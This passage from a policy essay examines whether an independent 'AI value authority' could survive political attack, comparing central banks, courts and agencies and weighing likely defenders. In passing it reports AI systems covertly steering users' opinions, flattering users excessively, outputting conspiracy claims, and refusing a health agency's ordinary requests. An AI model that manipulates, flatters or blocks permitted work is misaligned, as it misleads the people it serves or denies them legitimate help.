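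The protesters had won only a delay. In July parliament passed one part of the plan, which stopped judges from striking down government decisions as unreasonable. On 1 January 2024 the court preserved its own power by annulling that law, by eight votes to seven. In March 2025 parliament passed another law, which gives politicians more influence over the choice of judges from the next parliament onwards.

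By 2025 the court's defenders were much weaker. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the weekly protests stopped and the reservists reported for duty, most of them no longer willing to consider refusing. Bond investors can punish a government as easily during a war as in peacetime, because selling its bonds protects their own money. Strikers lose wages, and reservists who refuse to serve risk their comrades' safety, so people like them can defend a court for a few months but may struggle to do it for years.

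It is also hard to tell how many protesters wanted an independent court and how many wanted this court because they liked its rulings. Many were secular Israelis who usually agreed with its rulings on religion, while many religious and right-wing voters supported the plan. If the court had sided with the religious parties for the previous thirty years, the crowds might have looked very different.

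### The cases compared

The table shows how far each body's supporters met the four conditions for a defender.

| Body | Who stood to lose | Organised? | Quick, visible harm? | Wanted independence itself? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve (Cook) | Bond investors, banks | Banks yes, investors no | Possible, but little in this case | Yes, as a means to low inflation | Cook stays for now |
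| FTC | Consumers, some firms | Weakly | No | Unclear | President may dismiss at will |
| Statistics bureau | Investors, statisticians | Statisticians only | No | Yes | Commissioner gone, first nominee withdrawn |
| Vaccine committee | Patients, doctors, insurers | Yes | No | Doctors yes, insurers unclear | Members replaced, then a judge suspended the new ones |
| British budget office | Gilt investors | No | Yes | Only for reliable figures | Stronger legal protection |
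| Israel's Supreme Court | Secular voters, technology firms, reservists | Yes | Yes, until the war | Partly | Plan delayed, then partly enacted |

Independent bodies seem to have fared better when their defenders could hurt an attacker quickly, and whether those defenders were organised seems to have mattered less. Gilt investors forced a government to retreat without any organisation, while doctors had several organisations and could not stop Kennedy from replacing the committee. Cook's case fits this pattern less well, because the markets hardly moved and she still has her job. If investors protected her, it was because the judges feared what might happen in the markets.

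### Other explanations

Legal protection alone explains much of this. The statistics commissioner and the vaccine committee had no protection against removal, so Trump and Kennedy could dismiss them in a day. But legal protection does not explain why the Federal Reserve and the FTC fared differently, because the FTC's was if anything stricter. Its law listed the permitted reasons for dismissal, while the Federal Reserve's law requires only a "cause". Israel's court had weak protection, since a bare majority in parliament could change the rules, yet it held out longer than the FTC.

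The Supreme Court's own explanation is historical and has some merit, but that history is partly about defenders. Robert Morris, who ran Congress's finances in 1781, wanted a bank that would support the nation's credit through "the ties of private interest". Alexander Hamilton later insisted on private directors for the First Bank. Both men gave wealthy people a stake in a sound currency so that those people would protect it. If the Federal Reserve survives because it resembles these banks, it survives partly because their founders thought carefully about who would defend a central bank.

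The same history shows that rich defenders can be a handicap. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank in 1832, saying it made "the rich richer and the potent more powerful". He easily won re-election that year, and the bank lost its national role. The country then went without a central bank until 1913, through the panics of 1837, 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907. The Second Bank's shareholders had plenty to lose, but Jackson won votes by attacking them, and most of the harm from losing the bank came after he left office.

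The kind of power a body has may matter more than who defends it. The FTC makes rules and enforces them against companies, which is the kind of power the justices want a president to control. In the Slaughter ruling, Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that experts can do such work neutrally, because policymaking "almost always requires tradeoffs between competing values". In the Cook ruling, the justices also said they were not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve further powers with little connection to monetary policy. The Congressional Research Service expects future cases to depend on whether an agency resembles something from the founding era. An American AI value authority with power to bind companies would look more like the FTC than the Federal Reserve, and it would have no equivalent from the 1790s.

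Power cannot explain everything either. The statistics bureau gives no orders, and the vaccine committee only advises. Trump dismissed McEntarfer because her figures embarrassed him, and even a body with little power can embarrass a president.

These cases are also a poor sample. They are all famous fights, so they leave out attacks that politicians considered but abandoned because they feared the reaction, which is where strong defenders would have the most effect. They also leave out bodies that lost their independence without many people noticing. Trump or his health secretary carried out four of the six attacks, and a president who dislikes independent bodies in general may behave unlike most leaders. If attackers pick bodies that already look weak, defenders will also seem to matter more than they do.

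Six cases cannot show how much a defender adds when the bodies also differ in law, history and power, but they can rule out some simple claims. Israel's experience shows that a body ruling on contested values can find strong defenders with no direct interest in inflation or government debt, so an AI value authority would not necessarily be more exposed than a central bank. The statistics bureau case shows that investors may rely on a body every day and still do nothing when a president removes its head. None of the six bodies kept its independence through law alone. Those that won in court also had organised plaintiffs, worried investors or a protest movement on their side.

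## Why choices about AI values are harder to insulate than interest rates

Bond investors can tell within hours that a president has attacked a central bank, and they know they will probably lose money if the attack succeeds. If politicians took over an AI value authority, the people affected might not notice, and might not know whether the change was bad for them. Much of this difference comes from the kinds of decisions each body makes.

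### Five features compared

| Feature | Interest rates | AI values |
|---|---|---|
| Aim set by law | Stable prices, sometimes with high employment | Broad words such as "fair", which people read differently |
| Published measure of success | Inflation, every month | Scores for accuracy and political slant, but none for good values |
| Traded price that reacts to failure | Government bonds and the currency | Shares in AI companies, which might rise if the authority fell |
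| Who gains and who loses | Lenders gain from low inflation, some borrowers and workers lose | Changes with each decision |
| How soon errors show | Hours in markets, a year or two in prices | Days for a scandal, perhaps never for a slow change in opinion |

The law gives central banks looser aims than it appears to. Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but the Fed itself decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2 percent inflation. The law still narrows the argument, because most critics accept that stable prices are worth having.

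A legislature could tell an AI value authority to make AI systems fair and truthful, and hardly anyone would object. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that such principles are uncontroversial only while they stay abstract. Applying them requires trading one off against another. The authority would make those trade-offs itself, so it would have goal independence in practice, whatever the statute said.

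Published measures exist for parts of the job. Developers can test a model with matched prompts, such as requests to praise a Democratic senator and a Republican one, and count how often it treats the two differently. But somebody has to choose which prompts deserve equal treatment, since few people want a model to argue that vaccines cause autism as warmly as it argues that they don't.

Markets sometimes react to an AI system's values. In February 2024 Google's Gemini drew America's founders and other historical figures as people of the wrong race. Google stopped it from drawing people, and shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell about 4 percent the following Monday. The fall hurt the developer but no politician. If a president abolished an authority whose rules cost AI companies money, their shares would probably rise, and the president could cite the rise as proof that the decision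 was right.

Errors can also stay hidden for a long time. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their essays and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side, and most seemed unaware of the influence. If a widely used model influenced a whole country this way, researchers would struggle to find unaffected people for comparison.

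### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson studied how the distribution of gains and losses affects the politics around a government body. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students to examine regulators in the late 1970s because he doubted the popular theory that industries capture them. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's 1980 book on the subject, lists his four types of politics.

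| Gains | Costs | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Spread | Majoritarian politics | A state pension that most workers pay for and later draw |
| Concentrated | Spread | Client politics | A tax loophole for one industry |
| Spread | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Clean-air rules for factories |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group politics | A strike law that unions and employers fight over |

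Central bank independence resembles client politics, because lenders gain a lot from low inflation and can defend it, while the people who lose from high interest rates are numerous and poorly organised. A rule that makes AI companies change their products is usually closer to entrepreneurial politics, because each user gains a little and a few companies lose a lot. Such a rule often needs a political entrepreneur, perhaps a senator or a campaigner, to rouse the unorganised majority for long enough to get it passed.

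The body that enforces the rule is vulnerable once the entrepreneur moves on, because the public loses interest while the companies still deal with the body every week and have good reason to weaken it. The political scientist Melnick treats people who want clean air as a classic case of Olson's problem, with the costs falling mostly on a few companies. Congress nevertheless passed a strong clean-air law in 1970, and it is still in force. But the president can dismiss the head of the agency that enforces it, so the law's survival is weak evidence that an independent body would survive.

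The textbook chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land* classifies issues by which side is organised. It rejects Wilson's use of gains and costs because politics affects how those are distributed. Future victims of gun violence, one of its examples, cannot organise because they do not yet know who they are. People whom an AI system will mislead or treat unfairly are in much the same position.

DeLong relays a related question from another reviewer, Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. This is probably normal for many decisions about AI values.

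Even organised groups rarely make dependable allies. In The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012), John DiIulio quotes Wilson saying that agencies now face "a fiercely competitive collection of critics". Central banks have an unusual advantage because some of their critics would lose money if politicians took over.

### A limit on factual errors

Suppose an AI value authority writes 10,000 questions whose answers anyone can check, and bars companies from selling any model that gets more than 3 percent wrong. Three companies' models pass. A fourth company's model gets 5 percent wrong, and the delay while the company fixes it costs $200 million.

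The fourth company's 50 million users would each avoid mistakes worth $10 a year. Their total gain of $500 million is more than twice the company's loss, but like the savers in the earlier example, they are unlikely to organise, while the company, like the banks, is likely to lobby. The company would argue that the questions were unrepresentative and that foreign rivals faced no such limit.

But this authority would have some defenders. Hospitals and law firms that rely on AI systems could be sued over a model's mistakes, and so could their insurers. The three companies that passed have already paid to meet the limit and would gain from a rival's delay. These groups are organised, and they have some reason to want politicians kept out of it, since a minister who could change the limit might do so to help a favoured company. The companies' support could fade if their own models failed the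 next year's test.

The authority would still need to make awkward choices. A model can reduce its errors by refusing to answer difficult questions, so the authority would have to limit refusals as well as errors. It would also have to decide which questions have a factual answer. Whether a fetus can feel pain at 15 weeks is a question for scientists, but including it in the test would draw the authority into the dispute over abortion.

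### A rule on questions about abortion

Suppose the same authority decides how AI systems should answer questions about abortion. It requires them to give the medical facts that the main doctors' associations accept and describe the main moral positions without recommending any.

Even an approach that sounds moderate leaves hard cases. Suppose a woman in Texas, which bans nearly all abortions, asks a model how to get abortion pills by post. Explaining helps her do what the state is trying to prevent, while refusing withholds information that is easy to find elsewhere. Using either "fetus" or "unborn child" in the answer would also offend somebody.

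Americans disagree about abortion largely along party lines. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 85 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners said abortion should be legal in all or most cases, compared with 41 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners. Both sides have national organisations with money, lawyers and decades of experience. Under Wilson's scheme, the abortion rule and the error limit are both interest group politics, so the scheme alone cannot explain why the abortion rule is so much more dangerous for the authority.

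Groups that disliked a rule made by an AI value authority would attack the authority and demand that Congress take over the decision. Groups that liked the rule would defend it, but not necessarily the authority, because they would be just as happy if Congress wrote the same rule into law. If the authority reversed the rule a year later, the two sides would swap places.

Lenders know roughly what they get by defending a central bank. But neither side of the abortion debate can predict how an independent AI value authority will lean over the next twenty years, so neither knows what it would get by defending one. If the authority leaned predictably toward one side, the other side would notice and have a strong reason to abolish it.

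The dispute would also spread to the authority's other work. The company that failed the error test would have millions of angry voters on its side, and it could help pay for a campaign against the authority that never mentioned error rates.

### How far people disagree about AI values

People might hold strong opinions about abortion and still want an AI system to be neutral about it. Some evidence for this comes from a 2025 study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 language models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in most of the answers, though Republicans saw more of it. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using them. So the parties may agree more about what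 a balanced answer looks like than their quarrels suggest. But the study didn't ask participants who should have the power to decide what counts as balanced.

Opinion is divided on whom to trust to regulate AI. In a 25-country Pew survey in 2025, a median of 53 percent of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI well, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Within the United States, 54 percent of Republicans trusted their own country to regulate AI well, compared with 36 percent of Democrats, perhaps because a Republican was president. An authority that claimed to stand above politics would probably meet the same suspicion, at least at first.

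Governments have also begun to write rules on AI values, with different aims. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should be accurate and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

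The order's text favors one side. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies, and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it criticizes. Someone who thinks systemic racism is a fact could reasonably call a model that avoided the subject ideological. However, the order does not regulate the private market, and a company can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its model's instructions or test results.

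In December 2025, the White House budget director set out how agencies should apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the order's mention of diversity policies. Agencies must ask companies for documents such as their acceptable use policies. They may also ask for the results of political bias tests and a list of changes made to satisfy any other government. The guidance lapses after two years unless the budget director extends it, and a later president could cancel the order unilaterally.

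Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that companies supply their own test scores. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also belongs to a coalition that told the White House that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, breaks the order. The coalition's evidence included Grok outputs that alleged a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust deniers' arguments. The government kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok is a party to this dispute, but the case shows how much a neutrality rule depends on who enforces it.

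China's rules have different aims. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public there have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. A technical standard issued in 2024 sets numerical requirements for this. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of its model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer.

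China's test weakens the claim that nobody can measure AI values, since it shows that a regulator can write a test and publish a pass mark. But the test measures obedience to the state's view of what is acceptable, and no opposition party in China can campaign to change which answers count as correct. In a democracy, the choice of correct answers would become an election issue.

### The value judgements in monetary policy

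One objection is that setting interest rates involves value judgements too. Philosophers of science call one version of this the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never proves a claim completely, so anyone who acts on a claim must decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is a value judgement. *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Fjørtoft 2023) applies the argument to central banks and other unelected bodies.

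Suppose two central bankers agree that there is a 40 percent chance that high inflation will last unless they raise the interest rate. The first thinks that lasting inflation would do 7 units of harm and an unnecessary rate rise 3 units. The expected harm is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 from waiting and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from raising the rate, so she votes to raise it. The second thinks both mistakes would do 5 units of harm. For him the expected harm is 2.0 from waiting and 3.0 from raising the rate, so he votes to wait. They have the same forecast and disagree only about how much unemployment matters compared with inflation.

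Economic theory can hide value judgements. The time-inconsistency argument assumes that higher inflation cannot lower unemployment for long. If so, a very low inflation target adds little lasting unemployment. Fjørtoft cites an estimate by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller that, if the assumption is wrong, a target of zero inflation would leave 2.3 million more Americans without work.

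Canada's central bank prioritized price stability in the 1990s because it expected a healthy economy to follow. According to a study by Gabriele Contessa that Fjørtoft describes, the policy caused a recession or made one worse.

Other critics point out that monetary policy moves money between lenders and borrowers and raises the price of assets that mostly belong to the rich. They argue that unelected officials should not decide who wins and who loses.

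Both criticisms are sound, and they weaken any claim that central banks are purely technical. Fjørtoft concludes that central banks carry a medium amount of inductive risk and should take more account of the public's values, but he does not want to end their independence.

But he limits the role of values. Officials use them to decide how much evidence is enough, and still rely on the evidence to determine what is true. A central banker can work this way because whether inflation will last is a factual question. An AI value authority often could not. On abortion, for example, the moral question would remain even after its experts had settled every medical fact.

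Disputes over interest rates are easier to settle than disputes over AI values. If one central banker wants to raise rates by half a point and another wants no rise, they can agree on a quarter point and change it six weeks later. If the dispute is over whether an AI should tell a woman in Texas how to get abortion pills, there is no obvious midpoint between telling her and refusing.

### When central banks took on contested work

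If contested choices reduce support for an independent body, central banks should have lost support when they went beyond setting interest rates. After 2008 the Federal Reserve bought government bonds and mortgage-backed securities, and its assets grew from less than $1 trillion to nearly $9 trillion in 2022. The purchases lowered long-term interest rates, but they also helped some borrowers more than others.

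In *Financial Citizenship*, Annelise Riles describes the campaign for the "Audit the Fed" bill, which would have let Congress's audit office review interest-rate decisions. The bill drew support from both left and right, including the Republican senators Rand Paul and Ted Cruz and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. In January 2016 it won 53 of the 60 Senate votes it needed to advance.

In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the ECB had not shown that it properly weighed the side effects of its bond purchases, including the effects on savers and house prices. The court threatened to make the German central bank stop taking part in the purchases. The ECB supplied more documents, and the German parliament accepted them two months later.

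Central banks did much less on climate policy, but it caused trouble sooner. In 2022 Republicans boycotted a Senate committee vote on Sarah Bloom Raskin, Biden's nominee to oversee bank regulation at the Federal Reserve. She had argued that regulators should do more about climate risk. She withdrew after Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator, also opposed her. Powell promised in 2023 that the Fed would not become a "climate policymaker". In January 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration, the Fed left an international network of central banks that works on climate risk.

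These choices gave the Fed's opponents better arguments. Katz and Miran (2024), in *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, argue that people accepted an independent central bank while it produced good results and stayed out of party politics. They complain that the Fed bought mortgage debt into 2022, when house prices had risen by 20 percent in a year, and that climate work distracted it from supervising banks. They propose letting the president dismiss Fed governors at will, balanced by regional banks that answer to state governors. They give no evidence that public support fell for these reasons. Stephen Miran later joined the Fed's board.

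Polls do not settle the matter. In April 2023, only 36 percent of Americans told Gallup they had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in Fed chair Jerome Powell, the lowest for any Fed chair since Gallup began asking in 2001. But most people were probably thinking about prices, since inflation had passed 9 percent the year before.

Investors kept supporting the Fed because its bond purchases had raised the price of bonds they already owned, and because they still wanted low inflation. The Fed could also give up its climate work without damaging its main job. An AI value authority could not give up contested questions in the same way, because they would be much of its work.

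### Values that most people share

Not every choice about AI values is contested. Almost nobody wants an AI system to help someone make a nerve agent or a deadlier virus. Rival developers have similar rules against it, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude prohibits the model from helping with mass-casualty weapons, whatever its instructions. An authority that handled only such cases would have few enemies, and politicians would have trouble justifying attacks on it.

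Agreement is weaker on borderline cases. A vaccine researcher needs to know a lot about how viruses spread, and some of that information would also help an attacker. A strict rule would annoy universities and drug companies, which are well organised, while the people it protected would never know they had been in danger. In Wilson's terms this is entrepreneurial politics again, though the opponents would mostly want exceptions and have little reason to abolish the authority.

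The authority's exposure therefore depends on its remit, and would be low for mass-casualty weapons, moderate for factual errors and very high for abortion. But a remit written in general terms can grow. An authority with a duty to prevent "serious harm" would soon hear from people who think abortion is a serious harm, and from others who think withholding information about abortion is one. If it refused to rule on either complaint, the companies' own rules would stand, and people who disliked those rules could still blame the authority for leaving them in place.

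A narrow remit also weakens the reason for having an independent body. If nearly everyone agrees that AI systems should refuse to help make a nerve agent, a parliament can pass an ordinary law requiring them to refuse, and later governments would gain little by repealing it. Parliament might still want experts to decide which chemistry questions are dangerous, but those experts would need little protection from politicians who agreed with them.

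## Who might defend an AI value authority

An AI value authority would need little defence if it ruled only on nerve agents, but it would need powerful defenders if it also limited factual errors or settled moral questions. Seven groups deal with AI closely enough to be candidates. They would have to meet the same four conditions as a central bank's defenders: having something to lose, being organised, being able to hurt an attacker quickly, and wanting independence itself. Since no AI value authority exists, the evidence comes from similar cases, in which these groups had to decide whether to support a board, a regulator or a company under pressure.

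### AI developers and the plan for an industry-funded regulator

AI companies will sometimes ask for a regulator. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company temporarily disabled them. OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies objected, and officials lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. A test agreed in advance would have given the companies more certainty.

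Several of them wanted to copy FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that American brokers must join and pay for. It writes and enforces their rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, says he proposed an AI version in April and that Google adopted the idea in June. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan on 14 July. Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing. According to Claims Journal, Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised Hassabis's proposals, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who are usually bitter rivals.

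These companies wanted predictable safety testing. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that Google proposed that developers submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. A model could pass these tests regardless of what it told people about abortion or immigration. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

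Thomas tries to insulate the new body from politics. Given the Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC, he expects a president to be able to dismiss the heads of any agency that supervised it, so he would make the body's own board independent. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve terms of more than four years, and independent members would outnumber the industry's by two or three. But the supervising agency would have to approve every rule, and could write its own if the board failed to act. That arrangement might work for technical tests that few voters care about. On a contested moral question, a president could have the supervisor reject the rule.

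By early December 2026 no AI value authority appeared to exist. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, had complained about the push for government approval of models. The law professor Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for independent standards and audits, but against a regulator that the White House controlled.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord that relies on the companies to police themselves. The companies promised to set up safety controls and submit them to internal and outside reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). The accord is voluntary, although the Czech news site iDNES.cz reports in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) that Trump called it morally binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering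 giving it legal force.

Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their controls are to check that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". None of these commitments concerns the moral views a model expresses.

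The industry's response to trouble at an existing body is also discouraging. The US government has a small centre that tests AI models on a budget of $10 million a year. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who said that the centre's staff had recently been told to report informally to the White House. One director had lost the job within days, his replacement had resigned within months, and the centre had stopped publishing its findings. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, but no company seems to have imposed any consequences on the White House for weakening it.

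### Meta and its Oversight Board

Developers might still want an outside body to choose values. It could take the blame for unpopular answers, as central banks do for high interest rates, and its rules would also bind competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief scientist as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

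Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has gone further than most companies in accepting outside judgement. It created the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about which posts to remove. A founding member writes in Just Security that the Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta but its recommendations do not. When Meta took down a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, the Board overruled the company.

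On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct, letting users call gay and transgender people mentally ill, for instance. In April the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and asked it to assess their effect on human rights, but Meta kept the main changes.

This did Meta little harm. Its shares rose for twenty trading days in a row from mid-January, though investors were probably thinking mostly about its profits and AI plans. Civil rights groups and fact-checkers protested, but advertisers mostly stayed.

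Meta had no need to attack the Board, because it had always kept the power to write the rules that the Board applied. The Board had something like instrument independence, since Meta chose the aims. An AI value authority would take that choice away from developers, who would probably support it until it made them change a model in a way that annoyed their customers or a president.

### Investors in AI companies

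OpenAI once had a board that its investors could not vote out. The company began as a charity, and when it created a profit-making arm in 2019, the charity's board kept control. The directors had a duty to put the charity's mission of benefiting humanity before profit. Microsoft committed about $13 billion without getting a seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors pressed the directors to take him back. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return.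 Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Investors and staff had a lot to lose, were well organised and won in less than five days. They acted more forcefully than any defender of the Federal Reserve has, but they were fighting the insulated board.

The comparison with OpenAI's board has limits. The directors barely explained their decision, and the dispute was about whether they could trust Altman, not what values OpenAI's models should have. They also depended on the company, which would have been worth little without its staff. A public authority would survive if one company's employees quit, so angry investors would have to pressure politicians instead.

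In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. The AI industry would therefore probably be divided over an AI value authority, and Posen thought divided lobbies were weak.

Shareholders also have less reason than lenders to defend an independent body. They gain when the company sells more, so any limit on its product could cost them money. They might welcome rules that prevented scandals like Gemini's pictures of America's founders, but they would turn against the authority once it blocked a profitable product.

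### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A dispute in 2026 showed who would help an AI company defend limits on the use of its system against the US government. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude under a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two.

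The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department, and gave it three days to agree. When it refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

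Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. Anthropic's supporters acted mainly by filing amicus briefs, in which outsiders give judges their view of a case. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists filers including employees of OpenAI and Google, technology trade associations, the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges, and investors such as the Omidyar Network and other funds with social aims. Amazon and Google, which have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, did not file under their own names in the Washington case in its first six weeks, though both belong to trade associations that did.

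The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed, not because of anything Anthropic had said in public (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

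In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Lin's order still blocks the broader ban, but the department may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts.

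Two parts of the appeals court's reasoning would worry an AI value authority. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing the government's wartime needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". In Cook's case, Roberts and Kavanaugh worried about the whole economy. The September ruling went further. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain the department's operations, even if the company could not alter the model once it was in use. By that reasoning, values that an authority required every American company to build into its models could also be a supply chain risk.

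### Business customers and insurers

Microsoft was Anthropic's most powerful supporter, and it was protecting its own business, because it builds Anthropic's models into products it sells to the armed forces. The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic* reports that Microsoft agreed AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or start a war on its own. But it asked the California court only for a pause, and *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) adds that Microsoft preferred a "negotiated resolution" that set no wider precedent. Microsoft would presumably have accepted a deal that gave up both limits, provided its products kept working.

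Other businesses cared about procedure. A trade group for app developers complained that small firms could not tell what the ban covered. Wham (2026), in *Tech Industry Encouraged by California Federal Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*, presented Lin's ruling for Anthropic as a victory for normal contracting rules. Businesses like these might defend an authority whose rules they had already built into their products.

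They would turn against the authority if one of its rules made their tools refuse their requests. In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic fixed this with the agency. If an outside authority had required the refusals, no supplier could have removed them, and a drug company in the same position would probably have complained to Congress.

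Insurers have a more lasting interest in reliable AI systems, since they pay when a customer's system causes harm. They can pressure a careless company by raising its premium, but this doesn't work on a politician who attacks the authority. Insurers can also protect themselves without the authority. In late 2025 several asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from their policies.

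### AI company staff

Staff can hurt an AI company faster than almost anyone, as OpenAI's directors learned. They have also shown they care about how governments and companies use the technology. Between 37 and 50 employees of OpenAI and Google (counts differ), including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a brief supporting their competitor Anthropic. Dagens' *Military use of AI sparks industry clash* reports that nearly 900 technology workers signed an open letter calling for the same two limits.

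OpenAI nevertheless signed its own contract with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned, saying that domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons deserved far more public debate. Her resignation and the many signatures did not change the company's decision. In 2023, by contrast, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave at once, and Microsoft had promised them jobs.

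The July 2026 staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* was about how fast AI development should go. People who agree about speed may disagree about what a model should say on abortion, so such letters are weak evidence that staff would unite behind an authority's moral rulings.

Staff who want limits on military AI would welcome an authority that imposed them. If the authority decided instead that AI systems should do whatever the law allows, many of them would want it overruled. Their threats to resign would also frighten an employer much more than a president. A president might worry if enough researchers left the country, but that would take months to organise and years to have an effect.

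### Users

Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, and they can organise quickly when they lose something they like. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users complained, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it within a week.

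These users could hurt OpenAI by cancelling their subscriptions the same day, but a president would lose nothing from those cancellations. The protest also faded as people moved to newer models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time going ahead despite renewed protests. It said that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day.

These users might well have opposed an AI value authority. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter people too much. Many people liked GPT-4o's warmth, and an authority trying to stop models from encouraging emotional dependence would have to restrict some of what they liked. A slow change in how a model talks about politics would also be much harder to notice than GPT-4o's removal.

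### Professions and civil society

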